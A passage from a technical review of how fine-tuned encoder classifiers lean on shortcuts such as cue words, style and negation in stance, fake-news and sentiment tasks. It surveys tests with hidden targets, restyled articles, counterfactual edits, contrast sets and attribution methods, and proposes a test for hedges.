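Adding the original post made BERTweet slightly worse, even on replies for which people needed it. On those replies, adding it raised the score for supporting replies from 0.294 to 0.313 but lowered the score for denials from 0.206 to 0.167. Li and Scarton suggest that BERTweet may have done better on these denials without the original because of negation words such as "not". A rule that treated such words as signs of denial would misclassify "This is not OK" in reply to a report of a shooting, which accepts the report. They didn't test directly whether BERTweet used such a rule, and it can't have worked very well, since BERTweet scored only 0.206 on these denials without the original.

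They also tested the version of BERTweet trained with both tweets by replacing the original with a tweet about another rumour. Among replies that people could not judge without the original, 83% of its predictions stayed the same for denials and 54% for supporting replies. Among supporting replies that people could judge without the original, 58% stayed the same. BERTweet therefore did use the original tweet when judging support, but it used it about as much whether or not people needed it.

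In these data, the classifier's reliance on the reply is partly justified, because people also recognise "This is false" as a denial without knowing what it denies. But the classifier makes little use of the context even for the remaining replies, where people need it.

Li and Scarton's remedy combines a reply-only classifier with one that compares the reply with the original tweet. Like the reweighting method AFR, it gives more weight in training to examples that a first classifier handles badly. Here the first classifier is the reply-only one. The remedy raised the overall score to 0.510, and the score on replies that people need the original tweet to classify to 0.396. On the denials in that group, it scored 0.211, hardly better than before.

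### Subtracting the text-only route

Swapping the target is a more direct test than hiding it. In *SSR*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give the example of a tweet that mocks Hillary Clinton's claims to transparency by mentioning 30,000 deleted emails. BERT correctly labelled it "against" for Clinton, but gave the same label when they changed the target to feminism or atheism, which the tweet doesn't mention.

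They built several harder test sets from SemEval-2016. One leaves out tweets containing the words most strongly linked to each stance. Another uses Donald Trump as the target, which is absent from training. A third replaces each target with one the tweet doesn't mention, so the right label is "none". A fourth negates the target, for example turning "Hillary Clinton" into "NOT Hillary Clinton", and reverses the labels.

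Their own method, SSR, trains BERT on two extra tasks, deciding whether a tweet mentions the target and whether it takes any stance on it. A later method from the same group, CRAB, tries to remove the influence of the text alone. It has three routes to a stance, which use the text (*d*), the target (*t*) and the combination of the two (*c*). Each route gives every label a score, *J*, and the model adds them up:

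*Y*(*d*, *t*, *c*) = log σ(*J*_d + *J*_t + *J*_c)

Here σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To make a prediction, CRAB first calculates *Y* normally. It then calculates what *Y* would be if only the text were available, by replacing the scores from the other two routes with a learned constant. Writing the blanked inputs with asterisks, the method takes the total effect of all the inputs (TE) and subtracts the direct effect of the text (NDE):

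TE = *Y*(*d*, *t*, *c*) − *Y*(*d**, *t**, *c**)

NDE = *Y*(*d*, *t**, *c**) − *Y*(*d**, *t**, *c**)

TE − NDE = *Y*(*d*, *t*, *c*) − *Y*(*d*, *t**, *c**)

CRAB chooses the label for which this difference is largest. Suppose the target is a tax and an invented tweet reads "The attacks on the tax are ridiculous". Suppose also that "ridiculous" leads the text-only route to favour "against", and that the learned constant is zero.

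| Label | Text-only score | Other two routes | *Y*, all inputs | *Y*, text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | 0 | 2.0 | −0.13 | −0.69 | **0.57** |
| Against | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| None | 0 | −1.0 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.62 |

With all inputs, "against" scores highest. After the subtraction, "favour" scores highest, because the target and its combination with the text raised that label's score the most.

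The text-only route may also carry legitimate evidence, so CRAB trains it to do badly on SSR's two extra tasks. This is meant to make the text-only route capture shortcuts and leave useful information to the combined route. The next table shows the results.

| Test set | BERT, text only | BERT with target | SSR | CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.8 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Without the strongest cue words | 50.8 | 51.7 | 56.1 | 64.4 |
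| New target (Trump) | 11.4 | 28.1 | 37.7 | 40.8 |
| Target replaced | 32.0 | 47.1 | 59.7 | 56.9 |
| Target negated | 17.6 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 18.0 |

CRAB scored 13 points higher than BERT on tweets without the strongest cue words, which is good evidence that it relies less on those words. Most of its improvement comes from the subtraction. When the text-only route got no extra training, CRAB still scored 65.7 on these tweets and 37.2 on tweets about Trump.

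None of the methods handled negated targets well. BERT did no better with the target than without it, so it seems to have ignored the added "NOT" and kept its original answers, most of which were now wrong. The test is somewhat unfair because the training data contained no negated targets. But when Kaushal and colleagues trained BERT on negated targets, it still scored only 0.51 on the rebuilt merger data.

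CRAB also does not remove the shortcut from target to stance. Yuan and colleagues cite the 67% majority vote as a reason to remove it too, but leave that for future work.

Garg and Caragea tried to make encoders use the target by changing self-attention. Their Stanceformer adds a matrix *M* to the attention scores before softmax turns them into weights:

softmax( *QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ + *αM* ) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are matrices computed from the token vectors, and *d*ₖ is the length of the vectors in *K*. *M* contains ones where both tokens belong to the target and zeros elsewhere. The constant *α* is between 0.1 and 1, so the change multiplies the relevant weights by at most about 2.7 before softmax rescales them. On SemEval-2016, BERT improved by 1.07 points and BERTweet by 1.78. But *M* directly increases only the attention among the target's tokens, not the attention between the target and the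 text. The tests that hid the target also covered only the unmodified models, so these small gains don't show that Stanceformer made the models more dependent on the target.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, worked on sentiment instead. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to correct a larger language model's stance labels, using the text, the target and the larger model's explanation. Some of the extra training examples changed a text's wording and sentiment but kept its stance, and others reversed the stance. They measured bias by how unevenly the system found the different stances among texts with the same sentiment. With GPT-3.5 as the larger model, correction reduced this measure on SemEval-2016 from 18.1 to 11.3. Without the examples that changed only wording and sentiment, it fell only to 14.4, so training on rewordings helped,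 though some bias remained.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Target-aware training has made classifiers better at using the target but not reliable, and recent results suggest that the datasets are still part of the problem. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect stance in Arabic tweets about targets absent from the training data. Systems did better on electric cars and a new school calendar, which were unrelated to the training topics, than on women driving, which was related to one of them. Albalawi and colleagues suggest that lopsided opinion on some targets, uneven labels, and differences in dialect and sarcasm could explain this. If enough of the tweets about a target take the same side, a system can score well without working out how each tweet relates to the target.

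*Thakaa at StanceEval-2026* (2026) measured how much a description of the target helped its system. The average gain across three targets was 0.39 points, with no estimate of the uncertainty. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) found a significant benefit from such descriptions, but not from notes that a language model had written about each tweet. On datasets about people, notes containing words that attribute a stance harmed predictions more than neutral notes did. The tweets had not changed, so the classifier was responding partly to stance words that the tweet's author had not written.

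Encoders classify stance less well without a target when the dataset doesn't imply one. *LASTIST* (2025) tested a BERT-based model on a large collection of texts with no predefined target. The model's accuracy was 0.666 but its F1 was only 0.372, which suggests it did well mainly on the most common label. It did much better when the data concerned a single target, which supports the view that narrow datasets make the target seem unnecessary. There appears to be no published hidden-target test of ModernBERT, Ettin or DeBERTaV3.

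Targets that are full claims remain difficult even for much larger models. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) compared noun-phrase targets, such as "the tax", with claims, such as "the tax will not raise enough money". All five models did worse on claims, and GPT-5.6's F1 fell from 78.0 to 70.7. The study suggests that negation and conditions in the claim may be responsible. If so, larger models still have a milder form of the trouble BERT had with negated targets in 2022.

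## Paired texts that change the phrasing or the claim

Hiding the target can show that a classifier doesn't need it, but not which features of the text it uses instead. Paired texts come closer to showing this, because the two versions are meant to differ in only one respect. A classifier that follows the claim should keep its label when an editor changes only the phrasing, and change its label when the editor changes only the claim. The phrasing effect and the content effect from the tax example measure these two responses.

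A classifier can pass either test without identifying the claim. One that labels every text "favour" will give the same label when only the phrasing changes, and one that counts negative words will often give a different label when the claim changes. Most published studies run only one of the two tests.

### News rewritten in another style

The largest tests of phrasing come from fake news detection, where a classifier labels an article real or fake. Fake news is often sensational, so a classifier can learn to treat sober prose as a sign of truth. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) tested this in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* on three datasets, each half real and half fake. PolitiFact has 450 articles about politics, GossipCop has 7,916 about celebrities, and LUN has 7,500. The fake half of LUN mixes satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

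They fine-tuned classifiers on the original articles and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the real test articles in the style of a tabloid, the *National Enquirer*, and the fake ones in the style of CNN. The table gives F1 before and after the rewriting, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
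| DeBERTa | 86.3 → 74.6 | 73.8 → 71.0 | 83.7 → 53.3 |

Another table in the paper gives BERT's score on the rewritten LUN articles as 54.0. On LUN, all three models scored close to 50, the score expected from random guessing. A classifier that used style alone would have scored far below 50, because every test article now had the style of the opposite class. So the models were also using content, but style cancelled out most of its benefit. On GossipCop, style mattered much less.

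The result also depends on which tabloid GPT-3.5 imitated. BERT scored 68.5 on LUN when the tabloid was *The Sun*, 12 points higher than with the *National Enquirer*. Replacing CNN with *The New York Times* changed its score by less than 2 points. One possible reason for the lower score with the *Enquirer* is that imitating it adds exaggerations, which would make a true story partly false and "fake" a reasonable label.

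Wu and colleagues checked whether rewriting preserved content for the objective-tone rewrites they had made for training, but not for these articles. GPT-3.5, which had also written the rewrites, summarised the central claim of one version of each article and judged whether the other version supported it. It judged that it did for 86% to 89% of pairs.

Such a check can miss changes in hedging. In one of the paper's examples, a gossip story mentions photos of a young woman smoking marijuana. In the objective rewrite, the photos show her "allegedly" smoking it. The central claim is the same, but the author is less committed to it. Rewriting for register can therefore also change the hedging, and the score doesn't show which change the classifier responded to.

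The rewrites also differ from the training articles in that GPT-3.5 wrote them. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports how rewriting by a language model affects a detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a random fake article a higher "fake" score than a random real one. On PolitiFact, an ordinary detector had an AUC of 0.936 on the original articles, an average of 0.855 on versions in the styles of four news outlets, and 0.852 on summaries written with no instruction about style. Summaries leave out content, so this is not a clean control, but it suggests that the loss in restyling tests may come from almost any machine rewriting rather than from the change in style.

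Park and colleagues' other results resemble the earlier ones. Restyling hardly changed the AUC on GossipCop (0.865 to 0.845) but lowered it from 0.989 to 0.874 on a set of social media posts about COVID-19. They seem to have put real and fake articles into the same style in each test, which removes style as a cue instead of reversing it.

Fake news detection is also unusual because a reader often can't tell from an article alone whether its claims are true. Style is one of the few clues available, so relying on it is less of a fault than in stance detection, where the text usually contains the answer.

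### Training on several styles

Wu and colleagues reduced the reliance on style by training on rewrites. For each training article, GPT-3.5 wrote a sober version and a sensational one. Training then penalised the classifier when its probabilities for the rewrites, *p*_sober and *p*_sens, differed from its probabilities for the original, *p*:

style loss = ½ [ KL(*p*_sober, *p*) + KL(*p*_sens, *p*) ]

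KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The full training loss adds this to the usual classification loss and a loss for predicting which of four faults, such as a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 had found in the article.

With this training, BERT scored 81.4 on the restyled PolitiFact articles, 73.5 on GossipCop and 80.4 on LUN, close to its original scores. RoBERTa rose from 52.5 to 85.6 on LUN. Nearly all of this gain came from the rewrites, since RoBERTa scored 84.8 without the fault-finding task but only 53.3 without the rewrites.

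The method didn't lower RoBERTa's scores on the original articles. On LUN, its F1 actually rose from 82.1 to 93.0. Wu and colleagues explain that the news sites in LUN's test set don't appear in its training set, so a style learned from one site is little help with another. (They also describe the split as random, which would normally put the same sites in both sets.)

GPT-3.5 produced both the training rewrites and the test rewrites, so the classifiers may have adapted only to its style. Park and colleagues partly rule this out. When Gemini-Pro restyled the PolitiFact test articles, a detector trained with Wu and colleagues' method had an average AUC of 0.890, compared with 0.831 for an ordinary detector. Park and colleagues' own method, which trains on a wider range of tones, reached 0.912. There appears to be no restyling test of ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3.

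### Fact-checking with the style removed

A fact-checking model should compare a claim with evidence, but earlier research had found that BERT does just as well with the evidence alone. Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, suspected that BERT was relying on the evidence's style and emotion. They removed some of these signals and tested whether adding the claim then improved BERT's performance. They used claims from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, each with ten search-result snippets as evidence and a label of true, false or mixed. The gain in the table is the F1 with claim and evidence minus the F1 with evidence alone.

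| Change to the texts | Snopes F1 | Gain from claim | PolitiFact F1 | Gain from claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.295 | −0.003 | 0.282 | −0.038 |
| Keep only nouns, verbs and adjectives | 0.340 | +0.046 | 0.285 | −0.022 |
| Remove very common words | 0.304 | +0.043 | 0.303 | −0.023 |
| Make formal text informal | 0.332 | +0.028 | not reported | not reported |

Adding the claim began to help on Snopes, but it lowered the score every time on PolitiFact. Kelk and colleagues conclude that style and tone had become "a crutch" for fact-checking models.

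This is weak evidence because no version scored much better than random guessing, which would score about 0.33 if the three labels were equally common. Some of the changes also removed part of the content. "Not" is an adverb, so keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives deletes it, and standard lists of very common words include it too. The software that made text informal turned a reported taunt that Native Americans should "go back to India" into a suggestion that they travel there.

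The best Snopes score, 0.344, came from a model that also received information about the emotional intensity of the text. This model scored 0.038 higher with the claim than without it. If emotion distracts BERT from the claim, adding information about emotion should have had the opposite effect.

### Film reviews with the opinion reversed

Changing what a whole review claims is hard to automate, so for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to do it. The workers reversed the sentiment of positive and negative film reviews, with instructions to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. This produced 2,440 pairs, including 488 kept for testing. The table compares BERT with a simple classifier that weighs individual words and ignores their order. Each cell gives accuracy on the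 original reviews, then on the edited ones.

| Training reviews | Word-based classifier | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 / 91.2 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both of these sets | 83.7 / 87.3 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 edited | 87.8 / 76.2 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

An edited review keeps most of its words, including some, such as "romantic" and "horror", that happen to correlate with good or bad reviews. Because of these words, the word-based classifier's accuracy fell to chance. BERT's accuracy fell by only about 5 points, so it usually changed its label when the opinion changed. Adding the edited reviews to the 19,000 originals removed the gap without lowering accuracy on original reviews.

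BERT trained on the paired reviews also scored 4 to 5 points higher on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets than BERT trained on the same number of original film reviews.

These results don't show that BERT responds to what a review claims. The editors kept each film and its plot the same, but they changed the tone along with the opinion. The words they inserted most often include "great", "amazing" and "bad", and a classifier that gives such words enough weight will change its prediction when a review is edited. BERT could also distinguish edited reviews from originals with 77% accuracy, so the editing left detectable traces.

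Some of their edits show why hedges need to be checked one by one. One worker reversed praise for a film's world by changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another changed "more and more intriguing" to "only slightly more intriguing". The added words might appear on a list of hedges, but here they reverse the opinion, so the label should change too.

BERT did much worse in natural language inference, where workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis. After fine-tuning on all of SNLI, it scored 90.4% on original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with an edited hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise. A classifier that gets many of its answers from the hypothesis alone would show this pattern, because editing the premise changes the correct label but not the hypothesis.

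### Contrast sets

Experts who know a dataset can write more probing edits than crowd workers can. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers, often the datasets' own creators, slightly edit test examples from ten datasets so that the correct label usually changed. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly. One of the datasets covers sentiment and another covers stance.

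| | Film reviews (BERT) | Stance on debate claims (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original | 93.8 | 90.3 |
| Accuracy, edited | 84.2 | 85.7 |
| Consistency | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Human accuracy, original | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| Human accuracy, edited | 93.9 | 90.3 |

People did about equally well on both versions, so the edited texts were not simply confusing. The film reviews came from Kaushik and colleagues' collection. BERT scored 84.2% on the experts' edits and 88.3% on the crowd workers'.

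The consistency figures show how often a model failed to react to an edit. Each of these sets has two labels and one edit that swaps them, so a model that gets exactly one version right must have given both versions the same label. If the models were as accurate on the originals that the experts edited as on the original texts overall, BERT gave both versions the same label for about 22% of the film reviews, and RoBERTa did so for about 18% of the stance examples. These cases account for nearly all of BERT's errors on the film reviews.

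The stance examples are the cleaner test because only the claim changes, while the argument keeps the same wording. They come from PERSPECTRUM, a dataset that pairs debate claims with arguments for or against them. The editors reversed the claim, so that "Should uniforms be worn at school" became a question about banning them. An argument against wearing uniforms is then an argument for the ban, so a model can't classify both versions correctly from the argument alone.

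RoBERTa's 85.7% on PERSPECTRUM looks much better than BERT's 17.4 on the negated targets in SemEval-2016, such as "NOT Hillary Clinton". The difference probably comes from the training data. The SemEval classifiers were trained on a handful of fixed targets, none of them negated, while PERSPECTRUM's targets are full claims that a model has to process.

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but can't prove that it has none. Experts can write only a few of the possible variants of a text, and a model that handles those may still get others wrong.

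### Similarity scores that barely react to a negation

Encoders also score how close two texts are in meaning, for example a machine translation and a human one. BERTScore compares BERT's token vectors for the two texts. BLEURT adds a layer to BERT and fine-tunes the model on human ratings to produce a quality score. Both metrics should give a low score to a translation that reverses the meaning.

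In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, Saadany and Orăsan (2021) tested BERTScore on four altered versions of each of 100 restaurant reviews. For "But the staff was so horrible to us", one version changes "us" to "him", one changes "horrible" to "nice", one makes both changes, and the last is nonsense. The average scores for a single harmless change and a single change that reversed the sentiment were within 3 points of each other (out of 100). In a pizza review, changing "best" to "worst" gave a score of 0.86, and changing "crusted" to "layer" gave 0.90. Words with opposite meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, so pretraining gives them similar vectors.

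BERTScore did better on real mistranslated tweets, where its average fell as sentiment errors increased. Individual scores could still be badly wrong. A version that replaced "happiness" with "anger" scored 0.89, while a faithful translation in different words scored 0.52.

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, tried to fix BLEURT's handling of negation. They built a dataset that pairs each sentence with a negated version, scored 0, and a paraphrase, scored 1. They added human-rated translations so that the model would still detect other kinds of error, and fine-tuned a very small version of BLEURT on about 62,000 pairs. The table shows how much changes to a translation lower its score under the resulting model, NegBLEURT, and under the standard BLEURT-20. Higher numbers mean a larger drop in score.

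| Change | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Word repeated four times | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| All words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 |

BLEURT-20 reacted slightly less to a negation than to a stuttered word. BERTScore was a little more sensitive, at 0.21 for negations and 0.15 for opposites. NegBLEURT clearly fixed the problem with negation, but it hardly reacted when the words were shuffled. The figures for shuffled and repeated words contradict Anschütz and colleagues' report that NegBLEURT preserves or improves on BLEURT-20's detection of other errors. The cause may be the small starting model rather than the new training. Either way, a metric that nearly ignores word order can't reliably identify what a "not" applies to.

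The improvement on opposites is better evidence that NegBLEURT learned to do more than look for "not". But its training data included Wikipedia claims falsified by swapping in an opposite. When the researchers trained it without the Wikipedia data, its reaction to opposites fell to 0.10.

They gave similar training to MPNet, an encoder that turns whole sentences into vectors, with mixed side effects. Accuracy at classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative rose from 67% to 86%, but the average score for finding relevant documents fell from 43.1 to 36.1. One of the larger drops, from 46.5 to 19.5, was on ArguAna, which tests finding the best counterargument to an argument. Giving opposing texts on the same subject similar vectors helps with search but makes stance detection harder.

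BERT's results on edited film reviews show that a fine-tuned sentiment classifier has much less trouble with opposites. The weakness matters more if a researcher assigns stance without fine-tuning, by comparing each text with example statements. With that method, "The tax works" and "The tax doesn't work" could look like near matches.

### Adding hedges to sentiment data

None of these studies isolates hedges. Moore and Barnes (2020) come closest in *Multi-task Learning of Negation and Speculation for Targeted Sentiment Classification*. They inserted expressions of doubt into laptop and restaurant reviews and relabelled the sentiment towards each thing under review. For example, the label for the sushi changes from positive to neutral when "This is good, inexpensive sushi" becomes "I'm not sure if this is good, inexpensive sushi". They found that doubt and negation hurt performance.

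The correct label could change along with the phrasing, so a lower score may mean that a model ignored the doubt rather than relied on it too much. The reviews also include sentences that expressed doubt to begin with, so they are not strict pairs. The best models passed fixed vectors from Transformer ELMo, an older pretrained network, to a small recurrent network, so they were not fine-tuned encoders.

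Belem and colleagues isolated changes in certainty by making minimal edits to scientific findings, but they tested certainty scorers, which should react to a hedge. No published study appears to have added hedges to texts while keeping the stance or sentiment the same, then measured how a fine-tuned encoder responds.

### A test for hedges

Such a test would take fairly little work. Each item needs the four versions from the tax example, which combine a claim or its opposite with flat or hedged phrasing, and a control for length, which adds as many words as the hedge without expressing doubt. The scores below are invented for illustration, and each is the probability the classifier assigns to "favour".

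| Version | The tax works | The tax fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | "The tax works" 0.92 | "The tax fails" 0.10 |
| Hedged | "It seems the tax may work" 0.70 | "It seems the tax may fail" 0.24 |
| Neutral insertion | "The tax passed in March works" 0.90 | "The tax passed in March fails" 0.14 |

Before anyone runs the classifier, several people should label the stance of each version without seeing the other versions. A second group should then compare the versions and confirm that the hedged one makes the same claim less firmly and that the neutral one changes nothing important. The sushi review, for example, would fail because its hedged version no longer takes a side. Researchers should report how many items they drop, because keeping only the mildest hedges would make a classifier look better than it is.

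The phrasing effect for the tax is ½(0.22 + 0.14), or 0.18, and the content effect is ½(0.82 + 0.46), or 0.64. Replacing the hedged scores with the neutral ones in the phrasing formula gives a control effect of ½(0.02 + 0.04), or 0.03. The effect of the hedge itself is the difference:

hedge effect = phrasing effect − control effect = 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15

The subtraction matters because the phrasing effect is an average of absolute values, so it would be above zero even for a classifier that treats hedges like any other words. The next table adds seven more invented items.

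| Item | Phrasing effect | Control effect | Hedge effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Speed limit | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Phone ban | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Bus lanes | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Rent cap | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Curfew | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Recycling scheme | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| School meals | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
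| **Mean** | **0.20** | **0.05** | **0.15** | **0.63** |
| **95% confidence interval** | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.08 to 0.22 | 0.55 to 0.71 |

Each interval is the mean plus or minus *t* × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation across items, *n* is the number of items and *t* is 2.365 for eight items. We count items rather than versions because the six versions of a sentence are not independent. The interval for the hedge effect excludes zero, so this imaginary classifier does react to hedges, but it reacts about four times as strongly to the claim. With the same spread, narrowing the interval to 0.02 either side of the mean would take about 80 items.

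For the tax, the hedge lowers one score by 0.22 and raises the other by 0.14, so the changes average −0.04. The hedge mostly moves the scores toward the middle, but also shifts them slightly toward "against".

A test should use many hedges, including verbs ("seems"), modals ("may") and adverbs ("perhaps"), and spread them across the items so that the result doesn't depend on any single word. Half the items should express support in negative words, as in "Every attack on the tax fails", to detect classifiers that only count negative words. Researchers should also fine-tune the classifier several times, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

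Researchers can also compare the classifier's reaction with readers' own labels. Suppose 90% of readers label "The tax works" as favourable, but only 75% do so for "It seems the tax may work". A classifier that had learned to match readers would also lower its score by about 0.15. The invented classifier lowers it by 0.22, so its reaction would exceed theirs by only about 0.07. This comparison makes sense only if the classifier's probabilities match the shares of readers who choose each label on ordinary texts, which researchers can check with the same labels.

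## Evidence from inside the model

Paired texts show how much a classifier's output changes when an editor adds a hedge, but not how the classifier gets from the text to the label. Researchers can study this process too, because they have full access to an encoder's vectors and weights. A stance classifier's vectors may contain information about a hedge that the classifier never uses. The classifier may also use the hedge and the claim together, as the invented softener does in the tax example. Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether the vectors represent a hedge, whether the classifier uses it, and whether the classifier uses the claim.

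### Models trained to find hedges

BERT can learn to detect hedges. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, used transcripts of people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon from memory. They marked 1,728 words as hedges and about 38,000 as ordinary words, then fine-tuned BERT to label each token as the start of a hedge, the continuation of one, or neither. BERT's F1 was 0.908. GPT-4o, prompted with three examples, scored 0.712, largely because it flagged too many words, including fillers such as "uh". RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 did about as well as BERT or worse.

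A word list would not be enough to detect hedges, because "like" is a hedge in "he like went over" but a comparison in "it's like an open elevator". BERT sometimes confused the two. Paige and colleagues examined 100 of BERT's apparent errors and found that 34 were the human annotator's mistakes. Correcting the labels raised BERT's F1 to 0.925, but that figure is slightly inflated because the researchers looked for mistakes where the models disagreed with the annotator.

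*You might think about slightly revising the title* (Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell, 2022) compared BERT with handwritten rules. The data came from teenagers tutoring each other in algebra, and about 8% of the clauses contained a hedge. The hedges were softeners such as "kind of", markers of opinion such as "I think", and apologies such as "Oh sorry". The table gives the average F1 on these three kinds.

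| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 67.6 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 70.6 |
| Decision trees using the rules' output, word counts and other features | 79.0 |
| Decision trees using fixed sentence vectors | 35.0 |

BERT was only slightly better than the rules, and its score varied by a couple of points between runs. The decision trees did almost as well (78.2) using only the rules' output and counts of words and word pairs, so most of these hedges were recognisable from a few words. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, models readily came to rely on features this easy to detect.

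The last row shows that a hedge can also be hard to detect from a vector. The fixed vectors came from Sentence-BERT, an encoder trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Raphalen and colleagues suggest that it places "I think you should add 5" very close to "You should add 5". How well an encoder represents hedging therefore depends on its training.

### Why a good probe doesn't show use

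A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on an existing model's vectors without changing the model. If a probe can use a stance classifier's vectors to separate hedged texts from unhedged ones, those vectors contain information about hedging. A hedge tagger is less relevant because it was trained to find hedges, so its ability to do so reveals little about a stance classifier.

The stance classifier may still ignore that information. Suppose its final vector had only two entries, one for the side a writer takes and one for how cautious the writing is, and its score for "favour" were

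score = 3 × side + 0 × caution

A probe could recover the caution perfectly from the second entry, even though changing that entry would never change the score. If the zero were a 2, the probe would do equally well, but caution would strongly affect the score. Telling these cases apart requires a method that takes the classifier's output into account.

### Gradients and the COPA study

One such method uses gradients. The gradient for a word measures how fast the output would change if someone nudged that word's input vector. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) turns gradients into shares, so that the words of one input add up to 1:

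*s*(*t*) = ‖*g*(*t*)‖ / Σ ‖*g*(*t*′)‖, where *g*(*t*) = ∂*y*/∂*x*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the input vector of word *t*, *y* is the classifier's score, and the bars stand for the length of the gradient. The sum runs over all the words in the input. Suppose the gradient lengths for the words in "It seems the tax may work" were 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0, which add up to 4. "Work" would then have a share of 50%, and "seems" and "may" together would have 35%.

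The study applied this to COPA, a test of causal reasoning. Each item has a premise, such as "The woman hummed to herself", and two possible causes, such as "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous". The model has to choose the more likely cause. Some words correlate with the correct answer. When "a" appears in only one of the two sentences, that sentence is correct 57.5% of the time. RoBERTa scored 59.6% without seeing the premise, compared with 50% for guessing.

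Five English speakers wrote a mirrored version of each of the 500 training items to make these words useless as cues. Each mirrored item kept both answers but changed the premise to make the other answer correct. For example, the premise "The woman trembled" makes "She was nervous" the right choice. The table lists the five cue words to which BERT's sensitivity fell most after training on the balanced data. The last column covers the items in which only one answer contains the word.

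| Word | Share after original training | Share after balanced training | How often the answer with the word is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 7.98% | 4.84% | 25% |
| mother | 5.16% | 3.95% | 75% |
| went | 6.00% | 5.15% | 73% |
| down | 5.52% | 4.93% | 71% |
| into | 4.07% | 3.51% | 40% |

We would expect these falls if BERT had been using the words as cues, but the evidence is weak. The table shows only the largest falls. There was no clear pattern for words with a weaker link to the answer, or in RoBERTa. COPA items are also very short. In a 16-token input, an equal share would be 6.25% per token, so even "woman" was not dominating BERT's decisions. The figures are also relative, so a word's share can fall simply because other words gained influence.

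Accuracy gives better evidence of a change. On the 190 test items that RoBERTa had answered correctly without the premise, BERT's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 74.7% after balanced training. On the other 310 items, it rose from 71.9% to 74.4%. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 12 points to 0.3. When the balanced training set was no larger than the original one, the gap shrank to 4 points. The equivalent remedy in stance data would be to have equal numbers of hedged texts on each side.

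### SHAP

The length of a gradient has no sign, so it can't tell whether "may" pushes a classifier towards "favour" or "against". SHAP can. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the classifier's score. SHAP imagines adding the words one at a time, records how much the score changes when a given word arrives, and averages that change over every possible order:

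SHAP(word) = average of [ score(earlier words + word) − score(earlier words) ]

Long texts have far too many orders to try, so in practice the software estimates the average from a sample.

The phrase "no doubt" shows how SHAP values are calculated and what they can hide. Suppose that adding only "doubt" to a sentence about a tax lowers the score for "favour" by 2, adding only "no" lowers it by 1, and adding both raises it by 1. "Doubt" then changes the score by −2 if it is added first and by +2 if it is added after "no", so its average is zero. The average for "no" is ½(−1 + 3), or 1. A table of SHAP values would suggest that "doubt" made no difference, although it lowers the score by 2 without "no" and raises it by 2 with "no". Any method that gives each word a single number has this problem with negated hedges.

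Zhou and colleagues trained BERT on Yelp reviews with a planted correlation between the word "honestly" and high ratings. They then computed SHAP values for the model and averaged them over 100 test reviews.

| Words | λ | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 1 | −0.851 | −0.834 | −0.582 | 0.416 | 1.579 |
| All other words | 1 | −0.007 | 0.003 | 0.004 | −0.002 | −0.007 |
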